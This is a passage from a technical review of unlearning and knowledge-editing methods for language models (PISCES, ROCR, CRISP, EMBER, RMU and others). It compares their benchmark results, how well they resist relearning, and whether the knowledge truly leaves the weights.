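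Other tests are less favourable. Lin and colleagues tried to remove 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama 3.2 3B. The average probability of the original answer was 22.1% before editing. It fell to 13.8% with MEMIT and 1.4% with AlphaEdit, though with AlphaEdit it was still 10.2% on reworded prompts. ROME had almost no effect (21.9%). A variant of their own method, ZeroUnlearn, reduced the probability to zero but damaged neighbouring facts more than AlphaEdit did. None of these methods removed much on the question-answering set zsRE, where the probability was 33.8% before editing and 25.3% with the ZeroUnlearn variant, the best of the editors.

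*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edited Llama 2 7B to replace 40 facts about the real world with a refusal. Each reply's score was the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. The score was 0.82 before editing. AlphaEdit lowered it to 0.08 on the unwanted facts but only to 0.69 on the others. ROME and MEMIT lowered it to nearly zero on both, which means they had broken the model.

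Oddly, the same method did nothing in one study and wrecked the model in the other. The studies used different models, targets and numbers of facts, and results for these editors evidently depend a good deal on such choices. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to too many separate edits accumulating, and one of their experiments supports this. They joined the questions in groups of five, reducing 80 edits to 16, and ROME and MEMIT then did nearly as well as AlphaEdit. This method suits unlearning better than ordinary editing because every unwanted question can have the same refusal as its target, whereas in ordinary editing each question needs its own answer.

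An edited model can score low on the unwanted facts and still give replies that make no sense. When Li and colleagues asked a model edited with AlphaEdit who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it answered "204 years ago". Twenty human raters found the replies more trustworthy when the model had written a tailored refusal for each question before the edit.

### From facts to concepts

All these editors need a list of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer. To remove what a model knows about uranium this way, someone would have to list every relation in which uranium appears. For hazardous knowledge, the list would itself be hazardous, and it would surely be incomplete. An alternative is to find whatever relates to a concept in the value weights and remove it.

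In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) translated individual value vectors into vocabulary scores and looked for vectors whose top words clearly belonged to one concept. They used these to build ConceptVectors, a benchmark of a few hundred concepts and their vectors in two open models. As in the first author's separate study of fine-tuning-based unlearning, existing unlearning methods left the value vectors almost unchanged. But ablating a concept's vector directly removed associated knowledge and made the model less susceptible to adversarial prompts.

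This directly supports the first premise, at least for the concepts in the benchmark. The researchers chose those concepts because they could find a clear vector for each, so the benchmark cannot establish how many other concepts have one. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that many values are much harder to interpret.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, object to removing whole value vectors for a different reason. One vector may mix several concepts, and one concept may be spread over many vectors. Their method, PISCES, therefore edits parts of vectors. It has five steps:

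1. **Split the values.** PISCES takes a sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's outputs and applies it to the value vectors themselves, which is reasonable because the outputs are sums of scaled values. For neuron $i$, this gives a strength $m_f^i$ for every feature $f$.
2. **Select the concept's features.** The researchers calculate how much each feature raises or lowers every word in the vocabulary. They keep features whose highest or lowest words are dense with the concept and contain little else, and then check these by hand.
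3. **Select the neurons.** Let $\hat{m}_f$ be the greatest strength of feature $f$ in any neuron of the layer. PISCES edits neuron $i$ only if $m_f^i \geq \tau\hat{m}_f$, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Editing every neuron would add up many small errors of reconstruction.
4. **Reverse the features.** In the chosen neurons, PISCES replaces $m_f^i$ with $-\mu\hat{m}_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. The other features keep their strengths.
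5. **Write the values back.** The autoencoder turns the changed list of features into a vector, which replaces the original value weights.

Suppose one neuron's value has strength 3 on a "basketball" feature and 1 on a height feature, and the greatest basketball strength in the layer is 4. With $\tau = 0.5$ the threshold is 2, so PISCES edits the neuron. With $\mu = 1$ it sets the basketball strength to −4 and leaves height at 1. The neuron still fires on "Michael Jordan" but now pushes the model away from basketball. This is clearly an output-side edit, but "erasure" is an imprecise word for it because the neuron now writes the opposite of the old content, not just less of it.

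### How PISCES performed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RMU and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), the last of which trains a small add-on update based on the model's output probabilities. For every concept and model, they chose each method's setting from 100 candidates. They asked 50 open-ended questions per concept, and another language model graded the answers. To check for damage to related knowledge, they asked about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after removing Harry Potter. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, excluding passages that contained test answers.

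Every number below is a percentage of the original model's score. A good method has low numbers in the first and last columns and high ones in between.

| Model and method | Concept accuracy | Similar domains | MMLU | Concept accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
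| Gemma: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES has the best score in every column for both models, but some of the leads are too small to matter. Its concept accuracy of 14.3% in Gemma has a margin of error of more than four points, which includes ELM's 15.0%. In Llama, PISCES and RMU are practically tied on everything except relearning.

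PISCES resisted relearning much better than the other methods in Llama, which recovered 65.4% of its original accuracy after PISCES and 93% or more after each of the others. In Gemma, MEMIT nearly matches PISCES, but it also cut the MMLU score by over 40% and halved the model's ability to follow instructions coherently. A model in that state may do badly on questions about the concept because of this general damage, not because the concept was removed.

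After PISCES edited Llama, training on text without the test answers raised the model's accuracy from 7.7% to 65.4%. The model may have inferred some answers from the new text, but the simplest explanation is that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. It could remain outside the MLP layers, which are the only layers PISCES edits, or in early layers, where its method of choosing features is less reliable. On this evidence, output-side editing can make knowledge considerably harder to recover but has not yet removed it, as the second premise requires.

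Feature quality also mattered. Across the 11 concepts tested in Gemma, the model retained less accuracy after the edit on concepts with clearer and better-aligned features (a correlation of −0.72). Its MMLU score fell more for concepts that needed more features (−0.64). PISCES did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland and worse on uranium, for which the autoencoder had no comparably precise features. Eleven concepts is a small sample, but uranium most resembles a hazardous technical subject of these four.

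### Do neurons mix concepts?

The main objection to output-side editing is that a value vector serves more than one concept, so removing it to erase one concept also affects the others. PISCES works around this problem with sparse autoencoders, but it needs one for every layer, can remove only the concepts that the autoencoder has captured, and introduces some error into each vector it rebuilds.

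Two publications suggest the objection may be overstated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable as they are. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If both publications are right, a developer could often find the neurons for a concept and edit their values directly, without an autoencoder.

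However, a neuron can be clean enough to interpret but not to delete. In a gated MLP, a neuron's coefficient can be negative, and the neuron then writes the reverse of its value. Under Cammarata's condition about positive and negative activations, a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as clean. But both jobs use the same value weights, so setting these to zero ends both. A neuron with a "main" job may also have minor ones. Finally, Anthropic's finding, as worded, concerns what a neuron contributes at one time, whereas a value edit affects every input that activates the neuron.

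A neuron can also be too broad to target, even if it represents a single, understandable concept. If a neuron responds to all sport and nothing else, removing its value to make a model forget baseball would also damage what the model knows about tennis. Gur-Arieh and colleagues encountered this problem with autoencoder features, and did not count a feature as aligned with baseball if it represented sport in general. Hazardous knowledge probably raises the same difficulty, because a neuron for virology would be as useful for vaccine research as for anything dangerous.

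The new findings weaken the claim that values are inseparably entangled, but they don't establish that whole values are the right unit to remove. It would help to compare deleting whole value vectors with deleting only the selected features, using the same group of concepts. None of the four methods that Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared with PISCES deletes whole value vectors.

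## Editing how a memory is triggered

After PISCES edited Llama's value weights, training on related text restored most of the model's accuracy about the removed concepts. The alternative is to leave the stored content in place and prevent questions from triggering its retrieval.

There are many ways to ask a model for the same fact. Someone who wants Stephen King's year of birth can ask directly, leave a gap in a sentence, offer four options or have the model spell out the answer one character at a time. Ye and colleagues argue that an attacker has an unlimited supply of such forms, so a method that trains against some of them will miss others. But every form has to make the model recognise Stephen King, because fact lookup works on the vector at the end of the name. Editing the trigger to break this recognition should therefore defeat every form, including those nobody has thought of.

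There are endless ways to ask for a fact, but they don't all depend on recognising the same subject. "Who wrote *Carrie*?" names a novel instead of Stephen King, and a model can store the link from novel to author separately from the link from author to novel. An edit has to cover every subject that leads to the unwanted fact. The list may be short for one person, but it could be very long for a field such as virology.

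The main objection to editing the trigger is that the content stays in the weights, where any other route can reach it, such as a different subject, another language or further training that reconnects the old trigger. If an attacker can only send prompts, the practical question is how many of the prompts that retrieve the content the edit blocks. It may block more than expected, including prompts in other languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, so an edit to a shared feature could work in all three.

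The objection is much stronger when an attacker has the model's weights. In that case, it is probably best to edit the stored content as well. But a broken trigger isn't always easy to restore, and relearning tests have found large differences between methods.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

Researchers can measure whether a model recognises a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active at the last token of the name for one group but not the other. Each feature's score is the difference between two frequencies:

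$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active on 90% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To avoid features that worked for only one type of subject, such as films, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

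These features affect the model's answers. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-subject feature to the residual stream raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and it also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from every matrix that writes to the stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-subject feature made the model invent an answer about a player who does not exist. (The additions were about twice as large as the residual-stream vector itself, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.)

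The unknown-subject feature reduced attention to the subject's name in the later heads that extract the answer. This matters for unlearning because the feature may block extraction while the attributes are still in the subject's vector.

Anthropic also found that a model can recognise a name but have no other information about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and a feature for known entities switches this default off for Michael Jordan but not for the invented "Michael Batkin". Sometimes the feature fires on a name that the model only recognises, and the model then makes something up. Turning off such a feature could make the model refuse without removing any facts about the subject.

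### Moving a subject towards "unknown"

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) turned these features into an unlearning method in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They train the model to respond to the target's name as it does to fictitious people, which avoids the heavy compute of retraining a reference model.

They put features that score above 0.4 in a known set $K$ and those below −0.4 in an unknown set $U$. Then they fine-tune the model on the name alone, one randomly chosen layer at a time, to reduce this loss:

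$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j \in K} \max(z_j + c,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in U} \max(c - z_j,\, 0)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, and $c$ is 1. A known-subject feature with strength 3 adds 4 to the loss and stops adding to it once its strength falls to −1. An unknown-subject feature stops adding to the loss once its strength rises to 1. The loss can't go below zero, so training can end when it gets there. Gradient ascent, an older method that trains a model to make unwanted text less likely, has no such limit and can continue until the model breaks.

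The tests covered 100 famous people from the RWKU benchmark. The researchers stopped each method before accuracy on other knowledge fell by more than 10%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the targets fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, while accuracy on other knowledge hardly changed (83.9% to 83.5%). The best of nine alternatives, a version of RMU applied to the last token of the name, lowered accuracy on the targets to 56.9%. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the targets fell from 80.1% to 57.1%, while the best alternative lowered it to 71.6%.

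The method beat its rivals by a wide margin, but the models still answered about half of the questions. They answered 56.3% and 62.6% of the questions with adversarial prompts. If they had stopped recognising these people, the scores should have been far lower.

Yamashita and colleagues also tested whether the edit had affected lookup or only the final answer. For 20 people, they measured lookup as Geva, Bastings and colleagues had, by the share of the subject vector's top 50 tokens that relate to the subject. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged, even though for this test they had trained until the models gave no correct answers or reached 200 epochs. Their own method reduced it substantially in the middle and later layers.

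This is good evidence that the method can disrupt lookup itself. However, the measured models were trained for longer than those with the accuracy scores above, and without the limit on damage, so the more usable versions may have kept more. The loss also specifies what the features should do but not which weights should change, so the method targets recognition but may work by changing something else. Yamashita and colleagues did not test relearning.

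### Redirecting one subject to another

Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), the method of Ye and colleagues, makes a model process one subject as if it were another. It needs no training, and a single edit took 21 seconds on one graphics processor. To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, it has three steps:

1. **Find the old subject's key.** ROCR runs five sentences that contain "Stephen King" through the model and averages the coefficients at the last token of the name in one MLP layer. This average is the key $k_f$. The residual stream there, after the layer, is $h_f$.
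2. **Find the new subject's vector.** It runs sentences about Donald Trump and averages the residual stream at the same layer, which gives $h_t$.
3. **Connect the two.** It changes the down-projection so that $k_f$ retrieves the old output plus $h_t - h_f$. Because the layer's output is added to the stream, the stream at "King" should then be close to $h_t$.

ROCR protects other subjects with AlphaEdit's projection matrix $P$, and its update is AlphaEdit's formula with $h_t - h_f$ as the required change. If $k_f^{\top}Pk_f$ is 4, King's vector moves 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, of the way to Trump's. The vector for a key with half as much overlap moves by 40% of $h_t - h_f$. The update is called "rank-one" because every change is along the single direction $h_t - h_f$.

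When Ye and colleagues asked the edited Llama 3 for the title of King's first novel, its output was "The Art of the Deal". After a redirection to Tim Cook, the output described "Stephen Cook" as the chief executive of Apple, not a novelist. These answers reveal nothing about King's novels, but they are false statements about real people and sound natural enough to mislead someone.

Redirecting a name to a famous person worked better than redirecting it to an obscure one, perhaps because the model has more facts about famous people to compete with the old ones. Redirecting King to random noise worked only slightly less well than redirecting him to a real concept, so most of the effect seems to come from breaking the old trigger, and the replacement facts add a little. The edit worked best in fairly early layers, but not the very earliest. This fits the account of recall, because the edit has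 to act after attention has combined the parts of a name but before most of the lookup happens.

ROCR changes only one matrix, so any facts about King in later layers stay in the weights, and anything that produces a vector like his old one could retrieve them. The formula also implies that a description such as "the author of *Carrie*" triggers the redirection only to the extent that its key overlaps with King's. In the tests, ROCR lowered the probability of correct answers in every question format but left it well above zero.

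### Suppressing the features of a whole field

A field such as virology has no single name to redirect, but sparse autoencoders can supply features that respond to the field as a whole. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) leaves the model's weights frozen and trains a linear classifier on such features to detect when the running model is dealing with a topic it should forget. A developer can trace each detection to particular features. But the detector only protects copies of the model that the developer controls.

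In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to run-time methods and build the suppression into the weights instead. They select features that fire on many more tokens of hazardous text than of harmless text from the same field, and whose total activation is also much higher on the hazardous text. They then fine-tune a small add-on to the weights to weaken these features on hazardous text while keeping the residual stream on harmless text close to the original. This removes part of the usual trigger for memories in later layers, so for those memories CRISP is mainly a recognition-side edit.

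On WMDP's biology questions, CRISP reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with 34.5% for RMU. The methods differed more in collateral damage, with accuracy on school and college biology falling from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. Accuracy on the cyber questions started at only 41.0% and fell to 29.4% with CRISP and 33.7% with RMU. On Gemma 2 2B, RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions slightly more than CRISP did (to 27.8% against 29.7%) but again damaged ordinary biology more. These scores measure only how the models answer before anyone tries to restore the knowledge.

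### Subtracting a concept from token embeddings

EMBER, the method of Suslik and colleagues, works as follows:

1. **Collect tokens.** EMBER takes 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 neutral sentences from elsewhere in Wikipedia, and lists every token in them.
2. **Factorise their embeddings.** It approximates the table of embeddings as a product, $E^{\top} \approx ZY$. Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of that feature in the embedding of token $t$. Each feature may use only 1% of the tokens, so it has to describe something that a small group shares.
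3. **Score each feature.** The score is the feature's average strength in tokens that appear only in the concept's sentences, divided by its average strength in tokens that appear only in neutral ones:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t \in \text{concept}} |Y_{i,t}|}{\operatorname{mean}_{t \in \text{neutral}} |Y_{i,t}|}$$

4. **Select features.** EMBER keeps features that score above 2. A language model then describes what each feature's tokens have in common, without being told the concept, and afterwards judges whether the description fits. On average, 1.7 features per concept remained for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama.
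5. **Subtract them.** For tokens that appear only in the concept's sentences, EMBER changes the embedding to

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \text{selected}} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Suppose the embedding of "Hogwarts" contains 3 units of a Harry Potter feature and 1 unit of a school feature. With $\delta = 1$, EMBER removes the 3 units and leaves the school feature unchanged. With $\delta = 2$, it leaves −3 units of the Harry Potter feature, which points away from the concept. Suslik and colleagues tried values of $\delta$ up to 200 for each concept, and on both models accuracy about the concept fell quickly until $\delta$ was about 50. The stronger edits therefore remove the feature and also push the embedding far in the opposite direction.

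The controls suggest that over-subtraction matters. Adding random noise to these embeddings was much less effective than EMBER. The researchers also tried replacing each embedding with the average of the whole vocabulary, which removes everything that distinguishes one token from another, including its connection to the concept. Accuracy was still 62.8% in Gemma and 69.6% in Llama, compared with 49.4% and 45.8% with EMBER. Removing the concept from the embeddings is therefore not enough to explain EMBER's results. Over-subtraction probably adds to the effect by giving later layers a misleading input instead of just a less informative one.

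### Editing keys and values together

EMBER is meant to be used with an edit to the MLP layers. Suslik and colleagues combined it with RMU, CRISP, PISCES and a method of their own, SNMF, named after semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They took the factorisation from *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), which uses it to split a layer's coefficients into groups of neurons that tend to fire together. The key weights of a group give a direction $r$ that activates it, and the value weights give a direction $w$ that it writes. SNMF selects the groups related to the concept and weakens or reverses both directions in their neurons:

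$$k_i \leftarrow k_i - \delta_{\text{in}}(k_i \cdot r)\,r, \qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i - \delta_{\text{out}}(v_i \cdot w)\,w$$

The first formula gives both the narrow and the wide key edits of the toy neuron, whose key weights were (1, 0.5). Removing the direction (1, 0) with a strength of 1.1 gives (−0.1, 0.5), the narrow edit, and a strength of 1.4 gives (−0.4, 0.5), the wide edit.

Suslik and colleagues report that editing only the keys tended to unlearn more than editing only the values. The comparison is unusually direct because both edits come from the same groups of neurons. The team still chose to edit both keys and values, because editing the keys alone leaves the content in the weights.

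The tests used Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 18 concepts included Harry Potter, golf, COVID-19 and uranium, with 50 test questions for each. The relearning test was modeled on the one for PISCES, with training text that contained no direct answers. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. Each arrow goes from the figure without EMBER to the figure with it.

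| Model and method | Concept | Similar domains | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: unedited | 73.3 | 89.2 | 54.2 | |
| Gemma: RMU | 43.4 → 29.9 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 50.3 → 51.8 | 56 → 47 |
| Gemma: CRISP | 32.9 → 29.2 | 70.9 → 82.0 | 52.6 → 53.2 | 55 → 42 |
| Gemma: SNMF | 43.7 → 37.7 | 69.9 → 77.8 | 48.4 → 51.0 | about 44 with EMBER |
| Llama: unedited | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 | |
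| Llama: RMU | 22.8 → 22.2 | 78.0 → 81.6 | 62.2 → 62.0 | 70 → 47 |
| Llama: CRISP | 36.9 → 26.9 | 76.6 → 79.2 | 59.3 → 60.4 | 76 → 52 |
| Llama: SNMF | 43.8 → 29.1 | 75.1 → 76.4 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 35 with EMBER |

Adding a second edit improved accuracy in similar domains, probably because the researchers chose new settings for each combination, and with EMBER contributing to the removal, a gentler edit to the MLP layers was enough. Removal was slightly less effective on open-ended questions. Adding EMBER to CRISP raised Gemma's accuracy about the removed concepts from 2.1% to 10.1%, though accuracy in similar domains also rose, from 41.9% to 69.1%.

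PISCES, which edits values, had the opposite weakness when Suslik and colleagues tested it on eight of the concepts. It reduced open-ended accuracy to 6.5% in Gemma and 5.3% in Llama, but the models still answered 60.5% and 51.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. With EMBER, those scores fell to 37.0% and 33.5%.

The largest gains were in resistance to relearning. Llama recovered to 70% after RMU and 76% after CRISP, close to its original 84.4%. After SNMF with EMBER, it reached only 35%, a rise of about six points. Gemma also regained about six points after SNMF with EMBER, but from a higher starting point, so it ended slightly higher than it did after CRISP with EMBER.

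A smaller experiment repeated the tests with SNMF and EMBER applied separately, using five concepts and five random seeds. In Llama, accuracy after relearning rose from 23.0% to 67.9% for RMU and from 32.6% to 74.2% for CRISP. For SNMF without EMBER, it rose only from 45.0% to 54.2%, so SNMF's own edits account for much of the resistance to relearning. EMBER alone, which changed no MLP weights, went from 40.8% to 52.6%. Its edit held up better than those of RMU and CRISP, although both had reduced accuracy further before relearning.

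That weakens the objection that training can easily restore a broken trigger, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. A score of 52.6% is about twice what guessing would give. The original Gemma model uses one embedding table both to read tokens and to score possible next words. EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so an intact copy remains in the model. The edits also cover only English tokens, and Suslik and colleagues expect the same concept to remain accessible through tokens in other languages.

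The edited tokens also occur in text unrelated to the concept. EMBER changed at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama. For each token, a language model wrote a prompt that used it in an unrelated context, and the answers before and after the edit were compared. Most incoherent answers involved tokens that rarely occur outside the concept. After SNMF and EMBER removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model described the scent of a rose normally, but it defined romance as a musical style and got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Gemma could still identify Prince Harry after Harry Potter was removed.

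Methods that did not edit the embeddings produced a similar pattern, so EMBER is not responsible for all of this damage. Adding EMBER lowered average scores for fluency and following instructions by no more than 0.05 on a two-point scale. The damage could be greater for hazardous biology, which shares much of its vocabulary with medicine. EMBER would have to leave those shared words unedited or risk making ordinary medical answers worse.

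## What fine-tuning-based unlearning changes inside the model

ROME, PISCES and EMBER each start from a decision about which weights to change. Most unlearning methods instead fine-tune the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its behaviour is from the target, and the gradients determine which weights move and by how much. Only experiments on the finished model can show whether the resulting edit is recognition-side, output-side or neither.

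### The common losses

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, list the losses in general use. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an unwanted answer $y$, and $p_0(y)$ the probability that the original model gave it. Each method minimises one of these terms on the forget set:

- **Gradient difference** uses $\log p(y)$, which makes the unwanted answer less likely.
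- **NPO** (Negative Preference Optimization) uses $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$ with $r = p(y)/p_0(y)$, which has the same aim but pushes less as the answer becomes rarer.
- **DPO** (Direct Preference Optimization) uses $-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y')}{p_0(y')} - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)$, which favours another reply $y'$, such as "I don't know", over $y$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function.
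- **RMU** uses $\lVert h(x) - cu \rVert^2$, which moves the residual stream at one layer towards a fixed random vector.

All four usually come with a second term that protects the retain set.

The losses for gradient ascent and gradient difference have no lower limit. The gradient of NPO's term is the gradient of $\log p(y)$ multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before, which is possible for a long answer because its probability is a product over many tokens.

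None of these terms explicitly includes keys or values, so the gradients determine how much each changes. Take the toy neuron with key weights (1, 0.5) and a value of 2. On the prompt (1, 0), the gradient of its contribution is (2, 0) for the key and 1 for the value. One step of size 0.1 to reduce the contribution changes the key to (0.8, 0.5) and the value to 1.9, which lowers the contribution from 2.0 to 1.52. The key change accounts for 0.40 of this 0.48 reduction and the value change for 0.08. Other weights and inputs would give a different split, and in a real model the gradients also change attention and every earlier layer.

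The losses don't measure whether training has removed the fact, either. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) defines successful unlearning as leaving the model as uncertain about the answer as if it had never trained on the fact. NPO only lowers the probability of the old answer, which moves that probability to other outputs. The paper classes NPO as obfuscation, which adds competing answers and may leave the original association in place.

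### Restoring one part at a time

Hong and colleagues restored parts of the original model to test three explanations for why a model stops answering after fine-tuning-based unlearning. The training may change the coefficients, change the value weights, or cause the attention layers to pass on different information.

They used Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, and chose ten concepts for each model that it knew well. LLaMA's included Harry Potter and Star Wars, and OLMo's included eBay and diabetes. For each concept, they collected 6,000 passages from OLMo's training data or from a public replication of LLaMA's, and used them to unlearn the concept with DPO or gradient difference. They then restored one component in five consecutive layers at a time, asked ten questions about the concept, and recorded the scores the model gave every word in its vocabulary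 for the next 30 tokens.

Their Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) compares these scores, $L$, with those of the original model:

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(L_{\text{restored}},\, L_{\text{original}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(L_{\text{unlearned}},\, L_{\text{original}})}$$

MSE is the squared difference averaged over questions and tokens. A KRS of 1 means the restoration brought back the original scores exactly, and 0 means it brought the model no closer to them. If the MSE fell from 10 to 2, the KRS would be 0.8.

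Restoring attention in one layer also changes the input to later MLP layers, which changes their coefficients. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment but kept the other two components in their unlearned state.

| Component restored | KRS | KRS with the others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value weights, any layers | Under 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Over 0.3 | At most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
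| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention together | Over 0.9 at best | |

Attention contributed much less when it could not affect the coefficients, so it had worked largely by changing the coefficients in later layers. From these scores, Hong and colleagues conclude that such methods change how a model retrieves knowledge rather than the values that store it.

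### Are the values really intact?

The near-zero score for value weights is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. Suppose that unlearning changes a neuron's coefficient from $m$ to $m'$ and its value from $v$ to $v'$. Restoring the value changes the neuron's output from $m'v'$ to $m'v$. If $m'$ is zero, both products are zero, and the restoration does nothing even if training has completely overwritten the value. The score is therefore evidence that restoring the values does little to recover the lost answers while the coefficients stay as unlearning left them, but not that the values are unchanged.

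The result for coefficients is more informative because restoring them changes the output to $mv'$, which uses the unlearned model's own value weights. If training had replaced the content of those weights, the neurons would fire as before but produce a different output, and the KRS would probably be low. A score of 0.8 suggests that the values in the last layers still work.

Direct measurements also suggest that these methods leave the values mostly intact, but they count against the idea that the methods edit the keys. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compared weights before and after DPO and NPO in the 2,000 neurons most closely aligned with toxic language, and found that the directions of both the key weights and the value weights had hardly changed. The study concerned toxic language rather than facts, but it gives reason not to infer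 from intact values that the keys have changed, since both can stay nearly the same while the activations shift.

However, restored coefficients may carry part of the answer, and the risk is greatest in the last layers, where the original model has already computed the answer.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed that a single late residual-stream vector can supply the next token of a fact the model was never trained on. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, and another copy on the same data without 5% of the authors. The second copy correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers, presumably because many were ordinary words. When the researchers replaced its vector at the position making the prediction with the corresponding vector from the first copy, accuracy rose to 100%. The layer from which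 this worked reliably varied widely from token to token.

Hong and colleagues restored coefficients rather than the whole vector, so the two experiments are not equivalent. But without the same test on a model that never learned the concept, a high KRS could reflect either knowledge that survived unlearning or knowledge that the restoration brought in. The KRS also covers the whole vocabulary, including words that affect only the style of a reply, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the facts came back.

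### Comparing with a model that never learned the facts

Lee, Kim and Jo built this missing comparison into their Unlearning Depth Score, and reversed the direction of the transplant. They start with a full model that knows the facts and insert vectors from other models into it, one layer at a time, at the positions where it predicts the answer. Vectors from a model trained only on the retain set lower the log-probability of the answer by some amount $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$. Vectors from the unlearned model lower it by $\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}$. The layer's score is

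$$e = \frac{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_{\text{retain}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the drops are 0.5 and 2.0, then $e = 0.25$, and most of what the full model needs is still present in the unlearned model's vector. The overall score averages the layers, giving more weight to those with a larger $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$.

One study tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 1B with 400 of the TOFU questions. A score of 0.77 best separated models that had never trained on the facts, which scored higher, from models that had. At settings chosen by conventional measures, gradient difference scored 0.52, NPO 0.62, RMU 0.67 and DPO with a refusal as the preferred reply 0.69, so all four had removed some of the information but not enough. A variant of DPO that prefers a plausible alternative answer reached 0.82, which shows that a fine-tuning loss can remove enough by this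 measure. Training the model to reply "I don't know" scored 0.25. One model trained this way scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on names, book titles and every other type of answer.

A high score is weaker evidence than a low one because the transplants happen only where the model predicts the answer, so they measure how much of a fact has reached that position. If an unlearned model still retrieved the fact at the author's name but no longer carried it to the answer position, its score would be high even though the fact was still in the weights. The models had also learned these fictitious facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and knowledge from ordinary pretraining may be harder to remove.

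### RMU and the size of the random vector

RMU applies its loss inside the model, at an early layer. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a hazardous prompt adds a large vector to the residual stream, and the model's output becomes incoherent. When researchers cancelled this vector, the output mostly became coherent again, and the model recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on the cyber questions.

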